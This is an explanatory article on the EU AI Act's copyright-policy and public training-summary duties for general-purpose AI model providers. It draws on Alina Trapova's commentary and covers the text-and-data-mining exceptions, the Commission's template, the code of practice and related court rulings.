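# Alina Trapova on the EU AI Act's copyright and transparency duties for providers of general-purpose AI models

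## Alina Trapova's work and the law she comments on

Alina Trapova is a copyright scholar at University College London (UCL). She writes and speaks about how European Union copyright law applies to generative AI, software that produces text, images or music after training on very large collections of existing material. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, its general regulation on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required companies that supply the models behind generative AI to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

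Trapova's comments on these duties are mostly brief and appear in answers to a parliamentary committee, a podcast interview, and a running digest of copyright news that she writes with João Pedro Quintais of the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam.

### Career

Trapova became a lecturer in intellectual property law at UCL in January 2023, and co-director of its Institute for Brand and Innovation Law, according to *Alina Trapova*, a profile by JUS, a Norwegian provider of courses for lawyers. *AI and copyright* (2025), the transcript of a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee evidence session on 25 November 2025, lists her in the same post. The Kluwer Copyright Blog still listed her at UCL on 13 August 2026.

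She studied law at Sheffield and at Queen Mary University of London, then earned a doctorate at Bocconi University in Milan, where in 2021 she defended a thesis on authorship claims and machine learning. According to her profile at The Conversation, she was legal assistant to the President of the Boards of Appeal at the EU Intellectual Property Office, which registers EU trade marks and designs. CopyrightX's *Alina Trapova* (2020) notes that she worked in legal policy at the IFPI, which represents the recording industry worldwide. Before UCL she was an assistant professor at the University of Nottingham.

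In *Copyright for AI-generated works*, Trapova (2023) doubts that the EU has the evidence to justify extending copyright to works that AI systems generate on their own. Her academic work therefore does not simply repeat the arguments of the IFPI, which represents rightholders.

She is also a co-managing editor of the Kluwer Copyright Blog, where most of her writing on the AI Act has appeared. Since early 2023 she has convened about six round tables between copyright academics and people from the creative industries. She told the Lords committee that the first ones were very difficult to chair, and that the tone had since shifted towards practical solutions. She also found that the industries differ a good deal. Photographers, in her words, "are really struggling", while music has collecting societies with long experience of tracking and licensing works.

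### What she has published and said

Trapova and Quintais (2021) started their series, the *EU copyright law roundup*, on 6 April 2021. An issue normally covers three months of judgments, court opinions and policy news, with a few lines and a link for each item. The roundups are therefore better evidence of what the two authors thought worth reporting than of either author's opinion of it. Both names appear on all the issues below, which deal with the AI Act or the copyright rules behind it.

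- 10 April 2024: Trapova and Quintais note that the European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March, and that readers must still wait for the final text and numbering.
- 2 October 2024: Trapova and Quintais describe how the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, will organise the drafting of a voluntary code of practice. They disclose that Quintais will take part. They also make an exception to their habit of leaving out national judgments, for a Hamburg ruling on AI training data.
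- 6 January 2025: Trapova and Quintais report the first two drafts of the code, along with a joint letter in which creators' and rightholders' organisations call for a "meaningful implementation" of the Act.
- 14 April 2025: Trapova and Quintais reach the third draft. This *EU copyright law roundup* also covers a report for the French culture ministry by Alexandra Bensamoun, which proposes a form for the training summary.
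- 8 October 2025: Trapova and Quintais give both duties their fullest treatment in the series. The Commission had by then issued the final code and its template for the summary, and the *EU copyright law roundup* restates what each document is for.
- 22 January 2026: Trapova and Quintais report a Danish ruling on opt-outs and the appeal in the Hamburg case. The same *EU copyright law roundup* announces a Commission consultation on technical protocols for reserving rights.
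- 16 April 2026: Trapova and Quintais cover the European Parliament's report on copyright and AI. Their *EU copyright law roundup* also summarises the Lords committee's final report, which urges the UK government to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out.
- 6 July 2026: Trapova and Quintais record, in the *EU copyright law roundup* for the spring, that the Commission has consulted the public for a review of the directive containing the EU's exceptions for data mining.

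Outside the series, she discussed the transparency rule in the Parliament's draft of the AI Act on a June 2023 podcast from information labs. On 28 February 2024 she published a post of her own, *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI* (Trapova, 2024), about a failed British attempt at a code on copyright and AI. The UK Intellectual Property Office had gathered AI companies and rightholders in a working group, and the government dropped the project within a year of announcing it. Trapova approves of bringing opponents together but objects to how the Office did it. It issued no open call for members, and it gave seats to Stability AI and Getty Images, which were in litigation with each other and had not answered its earlier consultation. It published the terms of reference and the membership list, but no minutes or agendas. She contrasts this with the US Copyright Office, which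 livestreamed its listening sessions and received more than 10,000 replies to its consultation. She concludes that a code is "not merely wishful thinking", provided that its makers accept the burdens of an open process. Readers can use the post's criteria to judge the EU code, on which work began seven months later.

Trapova also wrote *Copyright across the genAI lifecycle* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) with James Hall, Thomas Margoni and Leona King. The post sums up a discussion among lawyers and computer scientists at a UCL workshop on 13 March 2026, so its statements are not necessarily her own views.

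Her most direct remarks on Article 53 come from the Lords session, where she appeared alongside Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law at Stockholm University. Trapova drew three lessons for the UK from other jurisdictions: legislators should give guidance instead of leaving questions to expensive litigation, standards should be harmonised and sit in one place, and countries should cooperate more because AI development crosses borders while copyright is territorial. She wanted solid evidence before any particular intervention. When the chair asked what "slow down" would mean for creators whose income was disappearing, she said she did not mean a pause. At the end, a member asked whether UK copyright law needs updating in the light of AI, and Trapova said yes, while Rosati said no as far as data mining is concerned.

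The second of those lessons was a criticism of the EU. Trapova told the committee that the EU's rules on AI and copyright are scattered across many instruments with different binding force, and that it is hard to see how they fit together. The two most important instruments here are a 2019 copyright directive and the AI Act itself.

### Copying and the two exceptions

In EU law, a work has copyright from its creation, without registration, if it reflects its author's free and creative choices. The author controls reproduction, which under the EU's 2001 copyright directive includes partial and temporary copies. Training a model usually involves copying works repeatedly, as software downloads, stores, filters and reformats them, then feeds them to the computers that adjust the model's numerical parameters. Each of these copies needs either the rightholder's permission or an exception in the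 law.

The EU has a closed list of copyright exceptions, while US law relies on fair use, an open-ended doctrine that courts apply case by case. Trapova told the Lords that the choice was between certainty and flexibility, and that the US Supreme Court's many fair use cases suggest that the doctrine remains unclear. Rosati thought the contrast was overstated, since courts also have to apply closed exceptions to the facts.

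The copyright exceptions relevant to AI training are those for text and data mining (TDM) in Articles 3 and 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive). The directive defines TDM as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
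| For what purpose | TDM for scientific research | TDM for any purpose, including commercial ones |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can the rightholder opt out? | No, and a contract cannot exclude the exception | Yes, by expressly reserving rights under Article 4(3) |
| How long may copies be kept? | For research purposes, including checking results, in secure storage | As long as the TDM requires |

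Under Article 4(3), a commercial developer may mine a work that it can lawfully access until the rightholder opts out, and after that it needs a licence. The rightholder must reserve its rights "in an appropriate manner", and the directive gives machine-readable means as the example for online content. Courts disagree about what satisfies this requirement.

It is also unsettled whether training a generative model counts as TDM. Quintais (2023), in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, called this a crucial legal issue. A Hungarian court has since referred questions about TDM to the Court of Justice of the EU in *Like Company v Google*, which was still pending in July 2026. The meaning of "lawful access" is unsettled too. Participants in the UCL workshop observed that the legislation hardly defines the term and that the courts have not clarified it. This matters most when a freely available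 page contains infringing copies.

A directive binds companies only through national law. Every member state had to write Articles 3 and 4 into its own law, and Poland was the last to finish, on 20 September 2024, after a controversial draft of its TDM provisions. Rosati told the Lords that governments had often transposed EU copyright directives unfaithfully, and she partly blamed them for the complexity that Trapova had criticised. The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly, so a model provider has to deal with one text of Article 53 and 27 national versions of the exceptions it refers to.

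### The two duties in Article 53

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A GPAI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other developers can build it into many different systems. Large language models are the usual example. The provider is the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. A newspaper that only uses a chatbot is not a provider. Trapova spoke of "AI companies" before the Lords and later added a note to the transcript saying she meant GPAI model providers.

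Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to adopt "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". They must use it in particular to "identify and comply with" any reservation of rights (opt-out) under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

Under point (d), providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, following a template from the AI Office. In it, they must describe what kinds of material went into the model and where it came from.

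According to the European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright academics, these duties entered the Act in the final stage of the negotiations, amid growing concern about how generative AI would affect creators' protection and pay. The duties also depend on each other. As Quintais pointed out while the Parliament was still working on its draft, the opt-out relies heavily on public knowledge of training datasets, because a rightholder who cannot find out what a developer used is unlikely to notice if the developer ignored a reservation of rights.

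Neither point gives anyone permission to copy. That question stays with the CDSM Directive and the national laws that implement it.

### One news photograph

Suppose a freelance photographer takes a picture of a flooded street and licenses it to a regional newspaper, which puts it on a free web page with a caption. The photographer chose the angle, the framing and the moment, so copyright very probably protects the picture. The newspaper adds a notice to its site reserving all rights against text and data mining, both for itself and on the photographer's behalf.

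A university team then downloads the page to study how the press portrays disasters. Article 3 covers this copy. The page is open to everyone, so access is lawful, and the reservation has no effect on scientific research. If the newspaper had put the picture behind a paywall, the team would have needed a subscription.

Some weeks later, a company's crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves their contents, collects the same photograph for a commercial image model. The company is not a research organisation and has to rely on Article 4, so the outcome now depends on the notice. If the reservation is valid, the crawler should skip the photograph or the company should buy a licence. The company can't avoid this by obtaining the university's collection, because Article 3 protects the copies the university makes for its research, and the company would be making new copies for a different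 purpose. If the crawler finds the photograph on another site that took it without permission, there is also the open question of whether the company had lawful access.

A similar dispute reached court when the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiles datasets of images and captions for AI training. On 27 September 2024 the Hamburg district court treated LAION as a research organisation and found that the German version of Article 3 covered its copying. The court therefore did not have to decide whether there was a valid opt-out, but Trapova and Quintais reported that October that it had indicated a reservation in ordinary language would be enough. They thought the ruling was probably the first in the EU on the TDM exceptions. It concerned the creation of a dataset, which comes before the training of a model.

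The company then trains its model and offers it in the EU. If it is a GPAI model, Article 53 applies. Under its copyright policy, the company should have equipped its crawler to recognise the newspaper's reservation. Its public summary must describe the body of material that includes the photograph, but need not describe the photograph itself. The AI Office checks whether the company has met these two duties. If the photographer wants compensation for the copying, they must bring a claim under copyright law in a national court.

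## The public summary of training content

The duty to publish a training summary originally covered only copyrighted material. Article 28b(4)(c) of the European Parliament's position on the AI Act, adopted in June 2023, would have required providers of generative AI to publish a summary of their use of training data "protected under copyright law". Trapova's podcast interview came out on 15 June, the day after the vote, according to the podcast's episode list, information labs' *AI lab* (2025). The interviewer remarked that it is not obvious what is copyrighted, and asked her whether such a summary was possible at all. information labs' notes for the episode include the question but not her answer.

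### Why a list of protected works is hard to make

Quintais, her co-author on the roundups, thought compliance was impossible. He said so in a May 2023 post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, and that September the interviewer in information labs' *1:1 with João Pedro Quintais* asked him to explain why. He argued that several features of copyright together make the task harder than any one of them would alone.

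The originality threshold for copyright is low. In its 2009 *Infopaq* judgment, the Court of Justice held that even eleven words from a newspaper article can be protected if they express the author's own intellectual creation. Most of what a crawler collects therefore has some claim to protection. The exceptions include a bare list of river levels, which has no copyright, and a poem from 1850, whose copyright has expired, so somebody would have to separate the protected material from the rest.

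Copyright needs no registration, so there is no register for sorting the training content by owner. The owner can also differ from one country to the next. If an employee writes a report, Dutch law generally treats the employer as the author, while under German law the employee remains the author and the employer has rights of use.

The files rarely identify the copyright owner, because metadata, the information stored with a file about its author and owner, is often missing or wrong. Teresa Nobre, legal director of COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for a larger public domain, told information labs that there is "no place that you can consult" to find out who owns or created a work. In the flooded street example, the crawler saves an image and a caption, but the file may not show that the copyright belongs to the photographer rather than the newspaper. The provider would also have to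 identify the copyright owner of perhaps a billion other images.

The seriousness of the problem depended on what the Parliament meant by a summary. A provider can't name every protected work, but it could name the collections that contain most of them. Brigitte Vézina of Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, told information labs that the clause was ambiguous and warned against burdening developers unreasonably. Nobre thought developers should only have to show that they had respected machine-readable opt-outs.

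### From protected works to all content

The final Article 53(1)(d) covers all content used for training, whatever its legal status, and so avoids the question of what is protected. Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". It suggests that providers name their main data collections and describe the other sources in prose. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) adds that the summary must cover every stage of training, including the later adjustments known as fine-tuning.

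A provider that knows it used a dataset can now name it without finding out who owns each item. The summary also becomes useful to people with no copyright interest, such as a researcher studying bias or a person whose details appeared on a scraped page. However, rightholders now have to work out for themselves whether the material described includes their works. This is sensible in one respect, since photographers know which pictures are theirs and the provider does not, but it only works if the summary is specific enough for rightholders to recognise their material.

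The duty is also limited to training content. Many chatbots look up web pages when a user asks a question and base the answer on what they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The European Commission does not require providers to disclose this material unless they also use it to train the model.

Both difficulties appear in *Like Company v Google*, the Hungarian case before the Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, is advice that does not bind the Court. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, so he considered the questions about training hypothetical. He accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users, a use that a provider can leave out of its public summary.

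### What the template asks for

The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must use it. Providers of open-source models must also complete it.

| Part of the template | What the provider has to give |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name and contact details, plus an EU representative if the company is based elsewhere |
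| 1.2 Model | Name and version, date of release on the EU market, any existing model it builds on |
| 1.3 Overall data | Kinds of data (text, images, audio, video), approximate size, types of content, latest collection date, languages |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, general description of the others |
| 2.2.1 Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and which kinds of data they contain |
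| 2.2.2 Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| 2.3 Crawled data | Names, purpose and behaviour of the crawlers, collection period, types of website, list of the top domains |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on users' chats or on data from its other services, and which services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | The AI models that generated training material |
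| 2.6 Other sources | Description, for example of digitised paper archives |
| 3.1 Opt-outs | Whether the provider signed the code of practice, and what it did to respect reservations of rights |
| 3.2 Illegal content | General description of the measures to keep it out |

The sizes in part 1.3 are very rough. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Providers would tick the same box for a model trained on 2 billion tokens and one trained on 9 trillion. The middle range is 1 million to 1 billion images for image data, and 10,000 to 1 million hours for audio and video.

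In part 2.1, a dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the provider used. The provider measures this after filtering and may not split a dataset to get below that threshold. A company that modifies somebody else's model and becomes its provider reports only the data it added and names the original model, so a reader may have to find the original model's summary to learn about the rest. If the original model was on the market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to publish its summary.

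### A crawl of one million domains

For a small publisher, the most important field is the list of domains in part 2.3. A provider must rank the domains by the amount of content it took from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized providers list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Suppose a company trains on pages crawled from one million domains. If the company is large, it has to list 100,000 of them and can leave out the other 900,000. For a small company, 5% would be 50,000, so the limit of 1,000 applies and it can leave out 999,000. The 5% rule only matters for crawls of fewer than 20,000 domains.

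If the regional newspaper with the flood picture ranks 60,000th, it will appear on the large company's list but not on the small company's. The photographer's own portfolio site, ranked 400,000th, will appear on neither. These ranks are invented, but a ranking by size will tend to leave out small sites, whose owners are also the least able to investigate by other means. Providers must make the list representative of the different kinds of data, which may help a site that consists mostly of pictures.

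If the newspaper is on the list, it learns only that the company used something from its site, not which articles or photographs. Entries have the form example.com, so for a blog hosted on a large platform, the list shows only the platform's name. If the newspaper isn't on the list, the company may still have used its content. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders on request whether they used content from a particular unlisted site, but providers can refuse.

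The newspaper can look for evidence in two other ways. It can search its server logs for visits by the crawler named in the summary during the stated collection period. A visit shows that the crawler fetched a page, but the company may have filtered that page out before training. The newspaper can also search for its pages in Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's public archive of web pages that many developers use, if the company gives the date of the copy it used. Common Crawl belongs in part 2.1 as a public dataset, so a company that trains only on Common Crawl has no domains to list.

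MLex reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the scope of the 10% rule was unclear. The most natural reading is a tenth of the domain names, as in the example. If the rule instead meant the largest domains that together hold a tenth of the content, the list could be far shorter and would probably leave out the regional newspaper.

### Trade secrets and the level of detail

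Writing about the draft in *How to train your GPAI model*, the law firm Slaughter and May expected developers and rightholders to fight over the template. Developers had grown more reluctant to disclose their training data as competition increased, while rightholders had long asked for more information. The choice and mixture of data affect a model's quality, and finding a good mixture takes many expensive experiments. A competitor with the full details could copy the mixture without paying for those experiments.

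The European Commission accepted a good part of this argument. Providers do not have to disclose the exact composition of their data, and they can give the least detail about the data that most needs to stay secret. They need to say very little about licensed datasets, on the reasoning that the rightholders signed the contract and already know. The Commission also decided that listing individual works would go beyond what the law means by a summary.

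Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed its own template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it recognised its categories of data sources in the Commission's version but complained that the Commission had watered down much of the detail, using broad ranges where Open Future had asked for precise sizes. The European Parliament's report on copyright and AI goes much further. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) quotes the report's call for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training", and notes that the Parliament wants the same for later uses such as RAG.

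An itemised list would answer the newspaper's question and cover the use at issue in *Like Company*. But providers would again have to decide which items are protected, as they would have under the 2023 wording. Listing every web address in the training data, protected or not, would avoid that difficulty, leaving objections to the list's length and the trade secrets in it.

The secrecy argument is stronger for some fields in the summary than for others. A complete ranking of domains would reveal to competitors something about how a company selects its data, but any website owner can already see a crawler's name in the server logs.

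### The summaries published so far

The large developers were slow to publish their summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* looked at what OpenAI, Google and Mistral released with their new models in the second half of 2025, and found only short descriptions that did not come close to matching the template.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a document about Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not carry its title. They wrote 242 checks to grade the five documents, such as whether a contact address is present or a description is clear. Documents received a full, half or zero mark on each check, and the important checks carried more weight.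 The researchers averaged the marks into a score for transparency (clear, complete, consistent and correct information) and one for usefulness (a document that people can find, open and understand).

Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, came first with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last with 33% and 25%. When asked about the model's training data, Microsoft had written that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Bria AI, which trains image models only on licensed material, also did well, partly because the template requires so little information about licensed data.

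A provider can lose marks without breaking the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward providers who volunteer more. One person scored each document and a second checked the result. The study could not test the domain list in the best summary, the one for Apertus, because it treated the usefulness of the crawled-data section as not applicable there. Apertus's result shows that a developer can fill in the template properly, but it doesn't show that a commercial developer could do so without any disadvantage, because Apertus is an open project with few data secrets to protect.

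Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the study's authors work, had found 39 and believed that 20 were missing. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reported average grades of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl did not give the version, and Mistral left out the name of its crawler, which a website owner needs to look for it or block it.

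Later that month the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By 2 December the AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, and by the lab's preliminary count 46 models still lacked one. Small open developers had the best grades, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta received C or C+ for transparency and no better than C for usefulness.

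OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is a typical example from a large developer. The first version is dated 29 July 2026, although the model reached the EU market on 23 April and the Commission expects publication by the day of release. OpenAI selected the highest range for every kind of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. It named its crawler, GPTBot, and stated that the crawler is designed to respect robots.txt, a file in which websites tell crawlers what they may collect. Instead of answering yes or no to the question of whether it had licensed data from rightholders, OpenAI added a third box, "Other", with a note about broad partnerships.

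In the field for domain names, OpenAI listed kinds of site, such as patent repositories, legal resources and regional portals, but no domain names. It stated that it had used public datasets of text, images, video and audio, but the only large one it named was Common Crawl, for text. Under the 3% rule, a provider can leave out every image dataset only if it used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3% each would add up to only 99%. The same applies to video and audio. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI used that many.

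The regional newspaper would learn from this summary that it should search its logs for GPTBot, but not whether OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 on its pages.

### What a rightholder can do with the information

Even a complete domain list would leave the newspaper with a legal problem. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, argues that transparency requirements alone are not enough, because their effect depends on the underlying copyright rules. In the EU, these rules let rightholders opt out, and better information about training data will not fix an opt-out that works badly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) similarly describes disclosure as necessary but not sufficient for copyright protection, because disclosure would not protect creators in the United States if fair use covers training on their works.

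If the newspaper finds its domain on a provider's list, it may still have no claim unless it had validly opted out. If it had, it must also show that the crawler visited after it posted the opt-out notice. OpenAI gives its collection period as roughly 2018 to December 2025. A newspaper that added its notice in 2023 could not tell from those dates whether its pages were collected before or after the notice, and would have to rely on its own server logs, if it has kept them.

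## The copyright policy and the code of practice

An opt-out helps the newspaper only if the companies that crawl its site look for it, and the CDSM Directive does not require them to look. Under the directive alone, nothing happens to a developer that ignores an opt-out until the rightholder notices and sues. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers, including open-source developers, to look for opt-outs as part of their copyright policy. The European Commission can fine a provider that neglects this duty up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if no rightholder has complained.

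The Act does not specify the "state-of-the-art technologies" that providers must use to identify rights reservations. The phrase suggests that the duty grows as technology improves. A crawler that could only follow simple commands in 2021 might now use a language model to interpret a website's terms of use.

Legislators left the details of the copyright policy duty to a voluntary code of practice. In their October 2025 roundup, Trapova and Quintais stressed that the code's copyright chapter covers only this duty, not the public summary. They also noted that the two duties overlap in part 3.1 of the summary template, where the provider describes the opt-out measures from its copyright policy. They did not assess whether the code's measures are adequate.

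### What signatories commit to

The chapter contains a general commitment to have a copyright policy, and five measures that spell out what this involves. Small companies can implement some of them in proportion to their size.

Under Measure 1.1, each signatory sets out its copyright policy in a single document, keeps it up to date, and makes particular people responsible for it. The code encourages signatories to publish a summary, but they may keep the policy itself private.

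Measure 1.2 covers lawful access. A signatory's crawlers may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. This second rule deals with well-known pirate sites. A court is unlikely to have listed a local blog that copied the flood picture without permission, so a crawler can collect the picture there without breaching the measure.

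Measure 1.3, on opt-outs, has two main parts. Signatories must use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, a text file that a website's operator places at the top level of the site. Each entry names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit, but a crawler can ignore the file. Signatories must also comply with other machine-readable opt-out protocols, such as metadata inside an image file, if these meet certain conditions. They have to publish information about their crawlers and offer a feed that alerts rightholders to changes. Companies that also run a search engine are encouraged to make sure that opting out of AI training does not harm a site's place in the search results.

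Under Measure 1.4, signatories must take proportionate technical precautions against model output that reproduces protected training content in an infringing way, and must prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Open-source providers, whose licences do not allow such restrictions, only have to alert users to the prohibition in the model's documentation. The measure applies whether the provider or another company builds a chatbot that uses the model.

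Under Measure 1.5, the signatory names a contact point for rightholders, accepts their complaints electronically and deals with them within a reasonable time, unless they are clearly unfounded or repeat an earlier complaint by the same rightholder. Complaints must allege that the signatory broke its commitments under the chapter.

### From the first draft to the final text

Independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The law professors Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard led the work on copyright. Trapova and Quintais date the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline.

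| Subject | Drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "Best efforts" to comply | Full commitment, if the protocol meets the conditions |
| Datasets from third parties | Checks before use | No checks |
| Infringing output | First, duties for the finished system; then limits on similar output from the model; then limits on memorisation | Safeguards against infringing reproduction of training content |
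| Openness about the policy | At first, public disclosure; in the third draft, only encouragement | Encouragement to publish a summary |

The experts had argued that robots.txt was the only international standard for opt-outs, so the code could demand full compliance with that protocol alone. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked for best efforts to comply with all other protocols. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* contrasted this with Article 4(3), under which an opt-out is absolute. If a provider misses a valid opt-out despite trying hard to find it, no exception covers its copying of the work.

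Rightholders objected to the best-efforts wording, and so did COMMUNIA, although it usually argues for wider freedom to use works. COMMUNIA welcomed the full commitment in the final text, but the conditions attached to that commitment have kept its practical gain small so far. The commitment covers a protocol only if an international or European standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used by rightholders and "generally agreed" in talks at EU level. Those talks have been slow, so robots.txt remains the only protocol that the code names and every signatory has promised to follow.

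COMMUNIA's main concern was that the early proposals would in effect require filters on what chatbots produce, with risks to fundamental rights. A filter that blocks anything resembling a protected text may also block a lawful quotation or parody. The experts switched to the term "memorisation", meaning that a model can reproduce parts of its training data, then dropped that too because it had no legal definition. Memorisation was decisive four months later in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics. The Munich regional court ruled on 11 November 2025 that the TDM exception generally covers AI training but not a model's reproduction of complete training data, as Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK* reports. OpenAI has appealed.

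COMMUNIA also called the loss of public disclosure a missed opportunity and complained that the experts had dropped all such commitments. The complaint is right about the policy document but overstated for crawlers, since Measure 1.3 commits signatories to make public how their crawlers handle robots.txt and other opt-outs.

At the end of July 2025, a coalition of about 40 creators' and rightholders' organisations rejected the code, the template and the Commission's guidelines as failing to protect their rights. Industry had the opposite complaint, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* records an objection that the provisions on opt-outs and complaints had become worse since the previous draft.

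The EU process was much more open than the failed British one by the standards of Trapova's 2024 post on the British code. Her post predates the EU code and does not make this comparison. The AI Office invited anyone with an interest to apply and published every draft, but the two sides still did not agree on the text.

### Who signed, and what a signature proves

The Commission published the first list of the code's signatories at the start of August 2025. It included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral, but no Chinese developers. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it has an adequate copyright policy.

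Providers that refuse to sign the code must still comply with Article 53. The European Commission (2026) told the Parliament in July that the AI Office supervises compliance by signatories and non-signatories alike. Signing mostly made the first year easier. According to Taylor Wessing's *Copyright in 2026*, the Commission had indicated a grace period for companies that adhere to the code, and consultation was expected to prevail over fines at first.

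According to the preamble of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025), adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. Nor does adherence constitute compliance with copyright law. Signatories remain responsible for checking their measures against each member state's version of the copyright rules before they copy anything there, and they can be liable if they don't.

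Suppose the newspaper has reserved its rights in a sentence at the foot of each page but has never edited its robots.txt file. A signatory's crawler reads the file, finds no restriction and copies the flood picture. The company has followed robots.txt, as Measure 1.3 requires, but the same measure leaves rightholders free to opt out in any appropriate manner. If a national court accepts the footer sentence as a valid opt-out, the company has still infringed copyright.

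Opt-outs illustrate the scattered rules Trapova complained about to the Lords committee. A directive creates the right to opt out, a regulation obliges providers to respect it, a voluntary code specifies robots.txt, and the other acceptable signals are supposed to appear on a Commission list that does not yet exist.

### Where opt-outs miss the work

A website's operator controls its robots.txt file but may not own the copyright in every work on the site. That copyright belongs to the work's creator or to whoever has acquired it. A photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's website, for example, cannot edit the newspaper's file. If the newspaper wants AI companies to use its articles but the photographer does not want them to use the picture, the file will allow both uses unless the newspaper lists the picture's address separately. COMMUNIA considers robots.txt particularly unsuitable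 for music and films, which mostly reach the public through platforms that other companies control, as when a singer's songs are on a streaming service.

The opt-out also doesn't follow a work that is copied to another site. If a reader copies the flood picture to a forum, a crawler visiting the forum will check the forum's file and find nothing about the newspaper. Metadata inside the picture could travel with it, but many websites remove metadata when users upload images. De Champris (2026) makes this point in *Copyright & AI*, written for the Disruptive Competition Project, a blog of a trade association for technology companies. He adds that anyone can alter metadata and that it cannot reliably show who owns a work. These are good reasons not to rely on metadata alone, but weaker reasons to ignore an opt-out that is still in the picture's metadata when a crawler opens it.

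Datasets compiled by third parties are a larger gap. The drafts would have required signatories to check them, but the experts deleted this requirement after criticism from every stakeholder group. Measure 1.3 now covers only crawlers that the signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. A newspaper may block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, but forget to block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Its pages can then enter Common Crawl's archive, which OpenAI named as a source for GPT-5.5. Copyright law still applies to this material, and the code expressly preserves rightholders' claims. But the signatory has not promised to check whether the pages came with an opt-out.

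Even a perfect opt-out signal works only if crawlers obey it. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission dated 19 October, says that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected. It also says that developers find it hard to determine a work's copyright status and to comply with the different opt-out mechanisms.

### What the courts accept as an opt-out

National courts have disagreed about the form an opt-out must take. The Amsterdam district court decided *DPG Media v HowardsHome* on 30 October 2024. Newspaper publishers had sued HowardsHome, which scanned their websites for a news monitoring service. Their robots.txt files excluded several named AI crawlers, including GPTBot, but not HowardsHome's. The court found no valid opt-out against HowardsHome, which could therefore rely on the Dutch version of Article 4.

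After this ruling, a publisher that lists crawlers by name has to keep the list complete. It can instead block all crawlers and then readmit the ones it wants, such as those of search engines. This is safer, but it turns away archives and researchers unless the publisher readmits them too.

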